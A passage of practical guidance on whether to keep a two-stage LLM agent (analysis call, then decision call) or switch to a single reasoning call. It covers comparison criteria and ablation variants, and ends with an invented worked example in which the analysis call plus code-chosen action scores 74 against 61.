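A builder should keep the two stages if they beat a single reasoning call on the same seeds, the single call used at least as many tokens, and the lead is at least twice its standard error. If the two designs tie, the split can still be worth keeping if the handover makes a long task much cheaper or people need to inspect the agent's beliefs. If a single reasoning call does as well for less money and time, and nobody needs the handover, the builder should drop the second call.

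The other versions show what to change. If hiding the raw signals lowers the score, the decision stage should receive them, or the analysis stage should report more. If supplying the true belief raises the score a lot, the analysis needs to improve, perhaps by using a program to track the probabilities. If the version with the computed choice scores best, code should replace the model in the decision stage, provided that the payoffs are known and opponents can't exploit a predictable rule.

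In the invented case, the builder should keep the analysis call and let code choose the action. This scores 74, compared with 61 for a single reasoning call, and also uses one model call per move. The builder should repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a new model may do just as well with a single reasoning call.
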